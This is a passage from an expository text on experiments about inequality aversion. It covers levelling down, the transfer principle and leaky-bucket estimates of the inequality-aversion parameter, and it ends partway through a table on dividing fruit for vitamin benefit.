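| ρ | e | Poorer and richer person's payoffs | Share of budget spent on the poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 20) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 16) | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | (2.5, 10) | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | (3.3, 6.7) | 67% |
| minus infinity | infinity | (4, 4) | 80% |

If the price of helping the poorer person were one, everyone in the table with a ρ below 1 would spend half the budget on each person. A spectator with a ρ of zero still spends half on each when the price rises to four. As the price rises, people with a higher ρ spend less on the poorer person and people with a lower ρ spend more. Economists often use a ρ of zero to separate people who lean towards a larger total from people who lean towards equality.

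Curvature and selfishness are separate traits in people dividing money with a stranger. Andreoni and Miller found that 23% of students always kept everything, 14% always equalized payoffs, and 6% always gave each token to the person it was worth more to. They assigned the remaining students to the nearest of these three patterns and fitted the function to each group. The roughly selfish and roughly total-maximizing groups had almost the same curvature (ρ of 0.62 and 0.67) but different weights (a of 0.76 and 0.58). The roughly equalizing group had a ρ of −0.35.

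Choices along a budget line can show where someone falls between maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum (maximin), but they can't distinguish maximin from a preference for equality. When one person's gain is the other's loss, the equal division also has the highest minimum. A student who always equalizes may therefore care only about the worst-off person or only about the gap.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, developed a graphical version that made it practical to collect many more choices from each person. They also used budgets for three people to compare how choosers weighed their own payoff against other people's with how they weighed two other people's payoffs against each other. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, a paper on the three-person version, found that people differed widely in both.

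Hong, Ding and Yao (2015), in *Individual social welfare preferences*, removed self-interest by making the chooser a spectator. Their 2010 paper describes a version in which 157 students in Beijing divided 20 budgets between two other people, at prices from 1 to about 10. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that the published study found a median elasticity of substitution (−1/e) of −1.20. Only about 20% of spectators were on the equality side of −1, where ρ is zero.

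The other 80% may still have cared substantially about equality. An elasticity of −1.20 corresponds to an e of 0.83. A spectator with that value who weights both people equally would divide the budget in the table about (2.2, 11.4), giving up a third of the possible total. The average choices suggest even larger sacrifices. The poorer person's share was 47% at a price of one, 22% at a price of five and 17% at a price of ten. At a price of five, giving the poorer person 22% leaves the pair with only 53% of the largest possible total. "Leaning towards the total" here means spending less on equality as its price rises, which many people who value equality would do.

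Some of the variation is also noise. In the 2010 paper, 56 of the 157 spectators divided the money unequally even when an equal split cost nothing, though 24 of those 56 came fairly close to equal.

### Sorting people into types

The size of each group depends on how strictly the experimenter defines it. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, one student in seven equalized payoffs in every decision, but each student made at most eleven. In Fisman, Kariv and Markovits's experiment, 76 people made 50 decisions each, and Hong and colleagues report that only two always equalized payoffs and two others always maximized the total. In Beijing, four of 157 spectators always equalized and four always gave the poorer person nothing. Hardly anyone follows a single principle at every price, so most people in any group are there because their choices come closer to its principle than to the others.

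Results also depend on who takes part. Müller and Renes (2021), in *Fairness views and political preferences*, found that egalitarianism was the predominant ideal in a broad German sample. Given Fehr and colleagues' comparison, some of the contrast with the student experiments is expected, because few members of the public have studied economics. The options may also matter, since none of the four Berlin menus above included an exactly equal division. Engelmann and Strobel note that ultimatum players accept unfair offers more readily when the alternative is only nearly equal.

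When people compare their own payoffs with others', they differ mainly in how they treat those who are better off. Charness and Rabin estimated that where the chooser had no money at stake, about 70% of choices reflected social-welfare preferences, 20% a dislike of gaps in either direction, and 10% a wish to come out ahead. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk derived their three types from the data instead of defining them in advance. They found that 12% of people disliked being behind, while the rest slightly favored people richer than themselves. Averaging the two groups gives a weight on richer people's payoffs that is close to zero, like the one Charness and Rabin found, but it describes neither group well. The same three types reappeared when participants repeated the tasks about three months later, which suggests that the differences between people are more than passing moods or random errors.

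## Whether people level down, and whether they favour transfers to the poorer

In most of the choices described so far, either the priority view or the equality view could explain a preference for the more equal option. Levelling down distinguishes the two views, since only a strong egalitarian would accept it. Under both views, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one with the same needs is an improvement, so neither view easily explains why some people would refuse it.

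Responders who reject an offer in the ultimatum game level down, since both players then get nothing, but they may do so only to punish the proposer. A cleaner test would use an inequality that the better-off person did nothing to create.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran such a test at Warwick University with 116 people, most of them students, in anonymous groups of four. Participants received money in each of ten rounds and could gamble with it. The two in each group whose surnames came first alphabetically received 30% more each round and then a large gift, which the computer announced to everybody. By then the favoured pair had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6. All four could then pay to destroy one another's money. Destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on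 the session, and brought the destroyer nothing.

Zizzo and Oswald found that 62.5% of participants destroyed some of the others' money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to stop this. At that price, the average amount destroyed fell to £3.10, from about £5.60 at the lower prices, but the share of people who destroyed something hardly depended on the price.

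Suppose four people have £11, £11, £6 and £6, and one of the poorer two pays £1, at 10p for each £1 removed, to bring both richer people down to £6. They now have £6, £6, £5 and £6, which is worse for three people and better for nobody. If we treat the money as well-being and use the same gap penalty as before, this is an improvement on the equality view only if k is above about 0.65. A moderate egalitarian would therefore not approve, because their k must be below one third in a group of four.

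Not everyone who destroyed money was trying to make the group more equal. About four in five of the poorer destroyers destroyed at least as much of the richest person's money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second richest's as of the third's. But they also cared about where the money had come from. For each extra unit that someone had received as a gift, the two poorer participants together destroyed about one more unit of that person's money, and they destroyed much less of what people had won by gambling. The favored pair showed no such concern about gifts. Some of them destroyed other people's money because they expected to lose their own, and one wrote "So I fried them first" on the final questionnaire.

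Zizzo's later *Fear the Evil Eye* removed the reason to destroy others' money pre-emptively. All participants made a decision, but only one, drawn at random, took effect, so nobody whose own decision counted could lose money to the others. Almost half still destroyed money, and together they eliminated about 23% of the other participants' earnings. Retaliation therefore explains only part of the Warwick result. Envy, a dislike of inequality, or resentment of an arbitrary gift could explain the rest.

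### Incomes that nobody chose

In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), Dawes, Fowler and colleagues had a computer assign incomes at random, so no one received more through favoritism and there was no behavior to punish. The participants, 120 students at the University of California, Davis, played five rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. After seeing everyone's income, they could spend money to change other people's incomes. Each unit spent added three units to another person's income or took three away.

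In the experiment, 68% of participants reduced somebody's income at least once, and 74% raised somebody's at least once. People who earned more than the group's average received 71% of the tokens used to reduce income, and people who earned less received 62% of the tokens used to raise it. This behavior did not fade over the five rounds.

Only the negative tokens bear on levelling down, and they are hard to justify as a means to equality when positive tokens cost the same. Suppose a person with 23 is in a group with three others who have 21, 25 and 37. Either token costs the buyer 1. A negative token brings the richest down to 34, which lowers the group's total by 4 and the sum of the gaps by 8. A positive token raises the poorest to 24, which increases the total by 2 and lowers the sum of the gaps by 4. The equality view favours the negative token only if k, the weight it gives to the gaps,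 is above 1.5.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula also doesn't explain who bought negative tokens. If the poorest of the four spends one unit on a token that takes three from the richest, the gap between them shrinks by two, but the gap between the buyer and each of the other two grows by one. The buyer's gaps add up to the same amount as before, and the buyer is a unit poorer. Under the formula, the poorest member should therefore never buy a negative token, whatever the value of α. But the poorest members spent 96% more on them than the richest did.

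Anger at people with high incomes fits the pattern better. Dawes and colleagues asked participants to imagine having 23 and meeting someone from their group who had received 37. Three quarters said they would be at least somewhat annoyed, compared with 46% when the figures were 19 and 22. Those who felt annoyed or angry spent 26% more on reducing high incomes. But they also spent 70% more on raising low incomes, which envy alone would not explain. Dawes and colleagues conclude that participants had egalitarian motives, though such motives don't explain all the tokens, since people with below-average incomes sent negative tokens to others below the average 12% of the time.

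### Opposing a gain that harms nobody

People can also level down by rejecting an improvement. In Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002), *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, groups of five voted on whether one or more members should receive more money while the others kept what they had. When participants did not know which position they would hold, they opposed such improvements about 10% of the time. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, the rate ranged from 5% in Taiwan to 20% in Russia. Once people knew their positions, the rate ranged from 7% in the United States to 28% in China, and in some cases reached 60%.

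Beckman and colleagues attribute the opposition to envy and malice, which the veil weakens because nobody yet knows who will be richer. But people behind the veil also give up a chance of receiving the extra money if they oppose the improvement, while people who know they will not gain give up nothing. A mild egalitarian might therefore support the improvement behind the veil but oppose it after learning that they will not gain. The 10% is also an upper limit on principled opposition, since some of those votes were probably mistakes.

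Envy is a less likely motive when people give up their own money to no one's benefit. *Pareto-damaging behaviors* reports an experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and another person, with options arranged in steps. At some points they could lower their own payoff without raising the other person's. Participants often did so, and this always reduced inequality. A strong egalitarian would make the same choice, but so would someone who felt uncomfortable about coming out ahead.

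### Children who would rather nobody had it

Children make similar choices with sweets and erasers. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter set out treats for two children, and one child decided whether both would get their treats or neither would. Some offers were equal (1, 1). The unequal offers gave some deciders less than their partner (1, 4, with the decider's share first) and other deciders more (4, 1). Blake and colleagues counted a child as averse to inequality if they rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones.

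In all seven societies, children came to reject (1, 4). They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in Mexico, where the children came from a small Maya village and mostly knew one another. Children came to reject (4, 1) in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they did so years later.

Rejecting (1, 4) takes little inequity aversion, since any α above one third is enough in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Blake and colleagues consider two explanations for such rejections, an early sense of fairness focused on oneself and a wish not to fall behind a rival. Earlier work with American children suggested that the motive was spite.

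Rejecting (4, 1) is much stranger. The decider gives up four treats and the child who was behind loses their only one, so kindness cannot explain it. Under the formula, a child would reject the offer only if β were above 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out any β of 1 or more as implausible. These older children either cared a great deal about equality or had another reason to refuse. Blake and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted a reputation as good partners, or had absorbed a norm of equal sharing. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on such a norm.

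Shaw and Olson (2012), in *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, found that children aged 6 to 8 would throw away an item rather than let one child have more than another, even when they could have kept it themselves. *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024) describes a later study by Choshen-Hillel, Lin and Shaw in which the child deciding had nothing to gain. Michael and Dan already have two erasers each, and the child can either give Michael a fifth eraser or throw it away. More than 90% of children in the United States and Israel threw it away, as did about 70% in China. When the spare item was a smartphone or money, about half threw it away.

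Envy cannot explain this, because the children were spectators. Taken at face value, it is the clearest case of levelling down in any of these studies, since moving from (2, 2) to (3, 2) harms nobody. But the children may have been worried about seeming to favor Michael. Most adults who imagined having one new computer for two outstanding employees chose to leave it in its box, explaining that people would otherwise call them unfair.

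*Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw, Montinari and colleagues, 2012) examines how much children care about appearing fair. The "veil" is a show of fairness, not a veil of ignorance. *Fairness develops early, Yale study finds* (Yale Daily News, 2012) describes a version of the experiment in which a child of about seven had two chocolate bars, another child was due to get two, and the first child could keep a fifth bar, give it away or throw it out. Children acted fairly more often when somebody was watching, which suggests that at least some of them cared more about looking fair than about an equal result.

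### Unfairness or inequality

The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom concluded from findings like these that there is no evidence that people mind economic inequality itself. In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), they argued that people mind unfairness instead, and that experiments don't separate the two because they give different amounts to equally deserving people. People asked to describe the ideal distribution of wealth in their country choose an unequal one.

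Several of the results above support this argument. The Warwick participants who had missed out on the gift cared about whether the others deserved their money, and Zizzo (2004), in *Inequality and Procedural Fairness in a Money-Burning and Stealing Experiment*, again found that perceptions of fairness did not depend only on who had more. Drell, in *"I only want one!" Children's Evaluations of Inequality by Choice*, cites evidence that children accept unequal shares based on effort or need by the age of six. A coin toss also makes an unequal division of sweets seem fair, whereas someone who objected to unequal results would object to (3, 2) whether or not a coin toss had decided it.

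The results of Dawes and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the view that people dislike unfairness rather than inequality. Their computer drew incomes at random, which is as impartial as a coin toss, and most participants still paid to change the outcome. Starmans and her co-authors could answer that people regard undeserved luck as unfair too. That may well be right, but many egalitarian philosophers object only to some people being worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If "unfair" covers every unearned difference, a dislike of unfairness is close to that form of the equality view.

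People may also accept an earned difference and still see something bad in it. For example, they may think that a hard worker should be paid more but regret the gap in pay. To find out whether they feel this regret, an experimenter would need to vary the size of the gap while keeping its fairness the same.

### A transfer between two people in the middle

Before the Alfaland study of the veil of ignorance, the economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell had used a questionnaire about the same imaginary country to test the transfer principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux report the answers that 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv gave to the 1999 version. The students learned that two economic programs would lead to different incomes for five people who were identical in every other way:

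- A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)
- B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

The students circled the program they thought would make Alfaland better off, or both if they thought the two were equally good. B results from A if the third person gives one unit to the second. Square-root priority favors B. So does the equality view for any positive k, because the gaps between all the pairs add up to 58 in B and 60 in A. A utilitarian who thinks money does more for poorer people also chooses B. Yet only 47% of the students agreed with the transfer principle. When Amiel and Cowell described the same kind of transfer in words, agreement fell to 33%. Students could change their first answer in light of the second question, but few did.

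Not all the others thought that the transfer made things worse. A student who followed maximin or cared only about total income would circle both A and B, because they have the same lowest income and the same total. The question in words may also have prompted disagreement, because one of its possible answers was that the transfer changes other people's relative positions, so nobody can tell which program is better.

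That answer suggests the most likely reason for rejecting the transfer. B brings the second and third people closer together but widens the gap between the poorest person and the next from 3 to 4, so someone who focuses on the poorest person can see B as leaving that person further behind. Most respondents did not object to transfers as such, and almost everyone approved of one from the richest person to the poorest.

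Anyone who reasons this way about incomes gives up separability, which the priority view requires, because their judgement of a transfer depends on the income of someone it does not affect. Suppose the person with 1 has 8 instead. The same transfer then changes (4, 7, 8, 10, 13) to (5, 6, 8, 10, 13). The recipient is now the poorest person, and the transfer narrows the gap between the poorest and the next poorest from 3 to 1. A respondent who cares about that gap approves of the transfer here but rejects it in Alfaland, though the same two people gain and lose the same amounts.

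But the question was about incomes, and the priority view is about well-being. Respondents may believe that poor people feel worse when the gap between them and the next-poorest person widens. Suppose that well-being equals income, except that the poorest person loses a tenth of a unit for each unit of income separating them from the next-poorest. The poorest person's well-being then falls from 0.7 in A to 0.6 in B. Under square-root priority, this lowers the score by 0.06, while the transfer itself adds only 0.04, so a prioritarian should choose A. The answers therefore count against separability for incomes, and against any policy formula that applies Atkinson's function directly to incomes, but they do not show that people reject separability for well-being.

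Amiel and Cowell also tested monotonicity, the principle that raising one person's income while leaving everyone else's unchanged is an improvement. Only 54% of the students agreed with it when it was presented in numbers, and 55% when it was presented in words. They mostly rejected it when the income that rose was already high. Schokkaert and Tarroux again suggest that respondents thought the poor would suffer from falling further behind. But that cannot explain why a study they also cite, McClelland and Rohrbaugh (1978), found limited support for the principle even when the question was about utility rather than income.

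### Paid rankings in Hannover

Questionnaires cost respondents nothing, so the answers might change with money at stake. Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, paid for choices among the 12 Hannover distributions, which students ranked from best to worst without ties. There were four versions:

- In the lottery, the figures were five equally likely prizes, and each student's ranking affected only their own payment.
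- In the veil version, the payments worked in the same way, but the instructions called the figures incomes in an imaginary country.
- Spectators ranked the incomes for five other students.
- Stakeholders ranked them for a group that included themselves, without knowing which position they would get.

The scores in the table are averages on a scale from 0 (worst distribution) to 11 (best), and incomes are in thousands of euros.

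| | Lottery | Veil | Spectator | Stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that fit the transfer principle | 65% | 58% | 62% | 46% |
| Improvements accepted | 93% | 92% | 83% | 81% |
| Score of (20, 25, 30, 35, 40) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Score of (20, 30, 30, 30, 40) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Score of (5, 10, 30, 50, 55) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Score of (5, 30, 30, 30, 55) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

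The acceptance rate of about 60% for transfers is only about 10 percentage points above chance. Because ties were not allowed, a student who ranked the distributions at random would have satisfied the principle in half of the comparisons. Stakeholders satisfied it in slightly less than half.

The "improvements" row covers 15 pairs in which one distribution is at least as high as the other at every position and higher at some. The acceptance rates are far above the 54% that Amiel and Cowell found for monotonicity, but payment may not be the reason. The lowest income rises by at least €5,000 in all 15 pairs, so none tests whether people oppose a gain that goes only to the rich. Acceptance also hardly depended on whether the better distribution was less equal, which suggests that most refusals were mistakes.

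The four distributions in the table also test the Alfaland explanation. A transfer between two people in the middle turns the first distribution into the second, and another turns the third into the fourth. As in Alfaland, each transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. Students who thought of the figures as prizes ranked the post-transfer distributions slightly higher, as cautious gamblers should. Students in the veil version ranked them lower, although their payments worked in the same way. The word "income" alone seems to have made them look at the pattern across people. Spectators, who had nothing at stake, were almost evenly divided, so their rankings only partly support the Alfaland explanation.

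Traub and colleagues attribute spectators' low support for transfers to a concern for fair procedures. Every distribution gave the students in a group equal chances, so a spectator who cared only about equal chances would have ranked distributions with the same average arbitrarily. This could explain an acceptance rate not far above 50%, but not the veil group's clear preference for evenly spaced incomes.

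Traub and colleagues infer that stakeholders, by contrast, wanted a distribution that was equal enough to avoid protest but still gave them a chance to come out ahead. A stakeholder whose ranking counted had to come to the front of the room, in full view of the people it would affect. Stakeholders gave an equal income of 30 for everyone a score of only 3.2, compared with 8.1 for incomes from 20 to 40. They gave the distribution that left one person with nothing a score of 1.2, compared with 6.4 when it was a lottery.

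## How much total income people would give up for equality

The transfers in Alfaland and Hannover left total income unchanged. Real redistribution rarely does, because taxes cost money to collect and may discourage work. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Economists have used his idea to estimate e, the inequality-aversion parameter for income, because the more leakage people tolerate, the more total income they would give up for equality.

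### From a tolerable leak to a parameter

On Atkinson's function, one more euro for a person with income y adds y^(−e) to the score. Suppose a tax takes €1 from someone with €3,300 a month, and a share s of it reaches someone with €800. The transfer is an improvement if

s × 800^(−e) > 3,300^(−e), which is the same as s > (800/3,300)^e.

The fraction 800/3,300 is about 0.24. Out of every €100, at least €49 must reach the recipient if e is 0.5, €24 if e is 1, €6 if e is 2 and €1.40 if e is 3. At e = 0 only the total counts, so any leak is too much. An e of 3 is an extreme view, since someone who holds it would approve of a tax that wastes more than €98 of every €100 it raises.

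### One Finnish sample, two answers

Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finnish adults. About 45% replied, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population. Respondents read about a tax increase on people with more than €3,300 a month to benefit people with less than €800 a month. Because high earners might work less and administration would cost money, only part of each €100 would reach the recipients. Each respondent saw one of four amounts that would reach them and said whether they still favored the tax increase.

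Later in the questionnaire, the same people imagined a wage negotiation and chose between two wage distributions. One was the actual Finnish distribution, though respondents were not told this, and the other was less equal, with higher wages in the middle and at the top. Pirttilä and Uusitalo designed four versions of the less equal distribution, one for each value of e in the leaky-bucket question. The remaining respondents in each row could not say which they preferred.

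| Value of e | Arrives of €100 | For the transfer | Against | For the more equal wages | For the less equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | 36% | 72% | 8% |
| 1 | €25 | 29% | 37% | 66% | 9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | 46% | 61% | 13% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | 44% | 58% | 19% |

Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median e below 0.5 based on the transfer question, because more people opposed the transfer than supported it even when half the money reached the recipients. They inferred a median above 3 from the wage question, because most people chose equality in every version. Nearly half of the respondents who had an opinion on both questions rejected the transfer and also chose the more equal wages, a combination that no single value of e allows.

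In the leaky-bucket questions, support fell by only six percentage points when the amount that reached the poor dropped from €50 to €1.50. Taken literally, and leaving out the undecided, this means that 55% of people have an e below 0.5, 35% have an e above 3, and hardly anybody is in between. It seems more likely that many respondents were for or against taxing the rich to help the poor and paid little attention to the leak.

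### The wage question does not test the values it names

Pirttilä and Uusitalo meant each less equal distribution to be exactly as good as the actual one for a person with the stated e, but the monthly wages they printed don't make the distributions equally good for that person.

| Distribution | Low earner | Middle earner | High earner | Value of e that makes it as good as the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
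| Actual wages | €1,570 | €2,340 | €3,480 | |
| Designed for 0.5 | 1,045 | 2,580 | 6,371 | 1.5 |
| Designed for 1 | 1,280 | 2,580 | 5,190 | 2.0 |
| Designed for 2 | 1,460 | 2,580 | 4,560 | 2.9 |
| Designed for 3 | 1,540 | 2,580 | 4,340 | 3.9 |

The last column follows from their assumption that wages are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of wages has a bell-shaped distribution. If σ² is the variance of that logarithm, the equally distributed equivalent is

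median × exp((1 − e)σ²/2).

At e = 1 the exponent is zero and only the median matters. The median is 10% higher in the less equal distribution, so a person with an e of 1 should prefer it and not be indifferent. Indifference requires

e = 1 + 2 ln(2,580/2,340) / (the increase in σ²).

In the version designed for a value of 1, the low and high wages imply that σ² rises from 0.096 to 0.298, so the value is actually 1 + 0.195/0.202, or about 2. The researchers' formula is correct for a 10% rise in the mean, but in the printed figures the median rises by 10% and the mean by between 14% and 35%. Schokkaert and Tarroux repeat the wages for the version designed for 1 and the claim of indifference.

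After the correction, the wage answers imply a median e above 3.9, which makes the puzzle worse. In the last version, the less equal wages would pay the low earner €30 a month less, the middle earner €240 more and the high earner €860 more. Three times as many people rejected these wages as accepted them. Self-interest is a poor explanation, since anyone near the middle stood to gain.

### Why the two answers differ

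One explanation is attachment to the status quo. The leaky-bucket question proposes a change to existing taxes. The wage question lists the actual distribution first and introduces the other with the words "Income differences rise". Someone who dislikes imposing a loss on anybody would refuse both to tax the rich to help the poor and to cut the wages of the poor to help everyone else. That person's e would appear very low in the leaky-bucket question and very high in the wage question. Schokkaert and Tarroux accept that this may contribute, but point out that other studies find a similar difference with other wordings. A direct test would present the less equal wages as the existing ones and ask whether people wanted to move to the more equal wages.

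Distrust of government could also lower the leaky-bucket estimate, because the state collects and spends the money. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), who told Americans about rising inequality. The information made people want to reduce inequality more but hardly changed their support for higher income taxes. Prompting them to think about how government works did affect their support for redistributive policies. *Normative Redistribution Preferences*, a study on the American registry for social-science trials, added a test of the distrust explanation in September 2025.

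Pirttilä and Uusitalo suspected that people support fair pay for workers but oppose unconditional transfers to people who are not working. Their wording mentioned that high earners would reduce their effort, which may have encouraged this opposition. They did not vary the reason money was lost in the transfer, so it remains unclear whether people object less to administrative waste than to discouraging work.

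### Estimates from other studies

Leaky-bucket questions had already produced low values of e. In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) put them to students in Australia and Israel and found a median e between 0.1 and 0.2, as Pirttilä and Uusitalo report. A formula based on the Gini index, the most common measure of income inequality, generally fitted the answers better than Atkinson's. In its simplest form, the Gini-based formula is the equality view's total minus a penalty for gaps, with k equal to one divided by the number of people. *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets* disputes the result, arguing that the design did not let students perceive inequality as either formula measures it and forced them to act as if they liked inequality.

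Comparisons of imaginary societies produce much higher values. Carlsson and colleagues had Swedish students choose between societies with different average incomes and income spreads. The median value was between 1 and 2, about ten times the figure from Amiel and colleagues.

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, removed the government from the question. Most of their roughly 4,000 American participants were spectators, who made choices about pairs of real people with after-tax incomes from $8,000 to $500,000. Each person in a pair had an extra $1,500. A spectator might choose between moving $500 from the richer person to the poorer and taking $1,375 from the richer to give the poorer $625. The second option gives the poorer person $125 more but takes $875 more from the richer. A spectator who finds the two options equally good values a dollar for the richer person at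 125/875 of a dollar for the poorer, or about 14 cents. In most versions, the researchers carried out one choice by one randomly selected participant.

Their estimates of e lie between 0.3 and 0.6. At the upper end, a dollar for someone with twice the income counts for 66 cents. About 65% of participants gave more weight to people with lower incomes. The estimates of e are still low, so distrust of government can hardly be the main reason for the low leaky-bucket estimates. But the experiment's design may itself lower the estimates. The even transfer leaves the pair with $1,000 and $2,000 from the experiment, and the uneven one leaves them with $125 and $2,125. A spectator who thought only about dividing the experimenters' money fairly would therefore avoid taking much from the richer person.

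The table converts each estimate into the amount that would have to arrive in the Finnish leaky-bucket question.

| Study | Method | e | Must arrive of €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues | Leaky bucket | 0.1 to 0.2 | €75 to €87 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Leaky bucket | below 0.5 | more than €49 |
| Capozza and Srinivasan | Paid transfers between two people | 0.3 to 0.6 | €43 to €65 |
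| Carlsson and colleagues | Comparing societies | 1 to 2 | €6 to €24 |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | Comparing wages (corrected) | above 3.9 | less than €0.40 |

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, find the same division in the wider literature, with values of 0.1 to 0.5 from transfer questions and 1 to more than 3 from comparisons of societies. They also asked 2,068 British adults how much a one-point gain in life satisfaction matters at different starting levels, and estimated a parameter of 0.48. They call this "not dissimilar" to the results of transfer questions about income, but the two estimates are hard to reconcile. By the relation 1 − e = (1 − a)(1 − γ), an e of 0.5 for income and a γ of 0.48 for life satisfaction imply that a, the rate at which money loses its usefulness, is only 0.04. An extra €100 would then help a rich person almost as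 much as a poor one. Few people believe that, so the income estimate is probably too low or the life satisfaction estimate too high.

Confusion may explain some of the low values. The parameter was −0.10 among the 21% of Layard and Oparina's respondents who said the questions made no sense at all, compared with 0.61 among those who said they made complete sense. A third of the Finnish respondents could not answer the leaky-bucket question, and others may have guessed.

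### Taxes that impose an equal sacrifice

All these estimates assume that people judge a tax by the incomes it leaves people with. *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation* (Tuomala and Weinzierl, 2020) summarizes US surveys in which the economist Matthew Weinzierl tested this assumption. In 2014, a majority of respondents chose a tax policy based on equal sacrifice over a more redistributive utilitarian one. Equal sacrifice is John Stuart Mill's principle that taxes should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. In 2017, Weinzierl found similar support for Adam Smith's idea that people should pay according to the benefit they get from the state.

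Suppose two people earn $10,000 and $100,000, and the state needs $11,000. If well-being is the logarithm of income, equal sacrifice means both pay the same percentage, so they pay $1,000 and $10,000 and keep $9,000 and $90,000. If taxes don't affect how much people work, someone with an e above zero would rather take the whole sum from the richer person, which leaves $10,000 and $89,000. A supporter of equal sacrifice cares about what each person earned before tax. Atkinson's function leaves that out, so they would appear to have a negative e, as though they liked inequality.

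This is consistent with the finding that most of Capozza and Srinivasan's participants favored the poorer person. Those participants were handing out a windfall that neither recipient had earned, while Weinzierl's respondents were judging a whole tax system. People can want everyone to pay a fair share of taxes and still give a windfall to whoever needs it more.

Economists can also work backwards from tax schedules to the weights that would justify them. Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that the public's weights fall with income three to six times as steeply as those implied by American income tax. Tuomala and Weinzierl find that the implied weights in most rich countries are too flat to fit the priority view, unless the usefulness of extra money falls with income much more slowly than economists usually assume. They suggest that policy may reflect a strong interest in helping the worst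 off and a weak interest in redistribution among everyone else. This is close to the floor constraint that most student groups chose. If many people think this way, estimates of e will depend on whether the poorer person in the question is below the floor.

### Which value a policy analyst can use

Pirttilä and Uusitalo found that answers to both of their questions predicted people's opinions on the level of taxation, its progressivity and unemployment benefits. In Capozza and Srinivasan's data, the weights predicted support for government redistribution just as well as party affiliation did. Researchers can therefore use either kind of question to compare how egalitarian people are, but policy formulas require the absolute value of e, which changes with the wording.

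The choice of e can determine major policies. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used an e of 1. The economist Partha Dasgupta called this unacceptably low. A higher value would justify much slower cuts in emissions, to spare today's poor. Survey evidence cannot settle the dispute, because the estimates in the table extend far to either side of 1.

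An analyst can instead report the e at which a policy breaks even. For a tax on people with €3,300 that benefits people with €800:

- If €90 of every €100 arrives, the policy is an improvement for any e above 0.07, which every estimate in the table that gives a range supports.
- If €60 arrives, e must be above 0.36, which is within the range of the transfer studies.
- If €20 arrives, e must be above 1.14, and only comparisons of societies or wages support a value that high.

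If an analyst must use a single number to evaluate a tax-funded transfer, an estimate from transfer questions is easier to defend, because respondents faced the same kind of decision. The estimate may still reflect their distrust of government and their views about who deserves help. If the analyst has already subtracted expected waste, using a parameter that is low because respondents also expected waste would count the waste twice. Similarly, if the analyst has already converted incomes into well-being, applying e would count money's diminishing usefulness twice, and the parameter needed is γ.

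## Distribution questions stated in health and well-being

To separate priority for the worse off from the fact that money is less useful to people who have more of it, some researchers have described the benefit itself, in milligrams of a vitamin, years of healthy life or points of life satisfaction. Most of their respondents still favor the worse off, often very strongly, but it is hard to be sure that they treat the same number of units as the same benefit for everyone.

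### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Between 1978 and 1980, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked applicants taking the Hebrew University's entrance examination which division of twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados between two people, Jones and Smith, was just (*On Dividing Justly*, 1984). Jones and Smith care about the fruit only as a source of vitamin F, and both want as much of the vitamin as they can get. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. They cannot trade afterwards.

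Avocados are useless to Jones, so suppose that Smith gets all of them. If Jones gets x grapefruit, Jones receives 100x milligrams and Smith receives

50 × 12 + 50 × (12 − x) = 1,200 − 50x.

When x is 8, Jones and Smith each have 800. Giving Jones all 12 grapefruit produces the largest total, because Jones gets twice as much from each one as Smith does. Jones then has 1,200 and Smith has 600.

Of 163 applicants, 82% equalized the benefit and 2% chose the largest total. Another 8% split each fruit equally, which gives each person 600 milligrams when both could have had 800. If milligrams measure well-being, an egalitarian would equalize with any k above one third. A prioritarian would need a much more extreme view. Square-root priority favors the largest total, and preferring (800, 800) to (900, 750), another of the options, requires a γ of about 7.8.

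Other applicants saw the same question with a Smith who absorbs less from each fruit.

| Smith gets per fruit | Equal benefit | Largest total | Jones's loss for each milligram Smith gains | Chose equal benefit | Chose largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 800 each | 1,200 and 600 | 2 mg | 82% | 2% |
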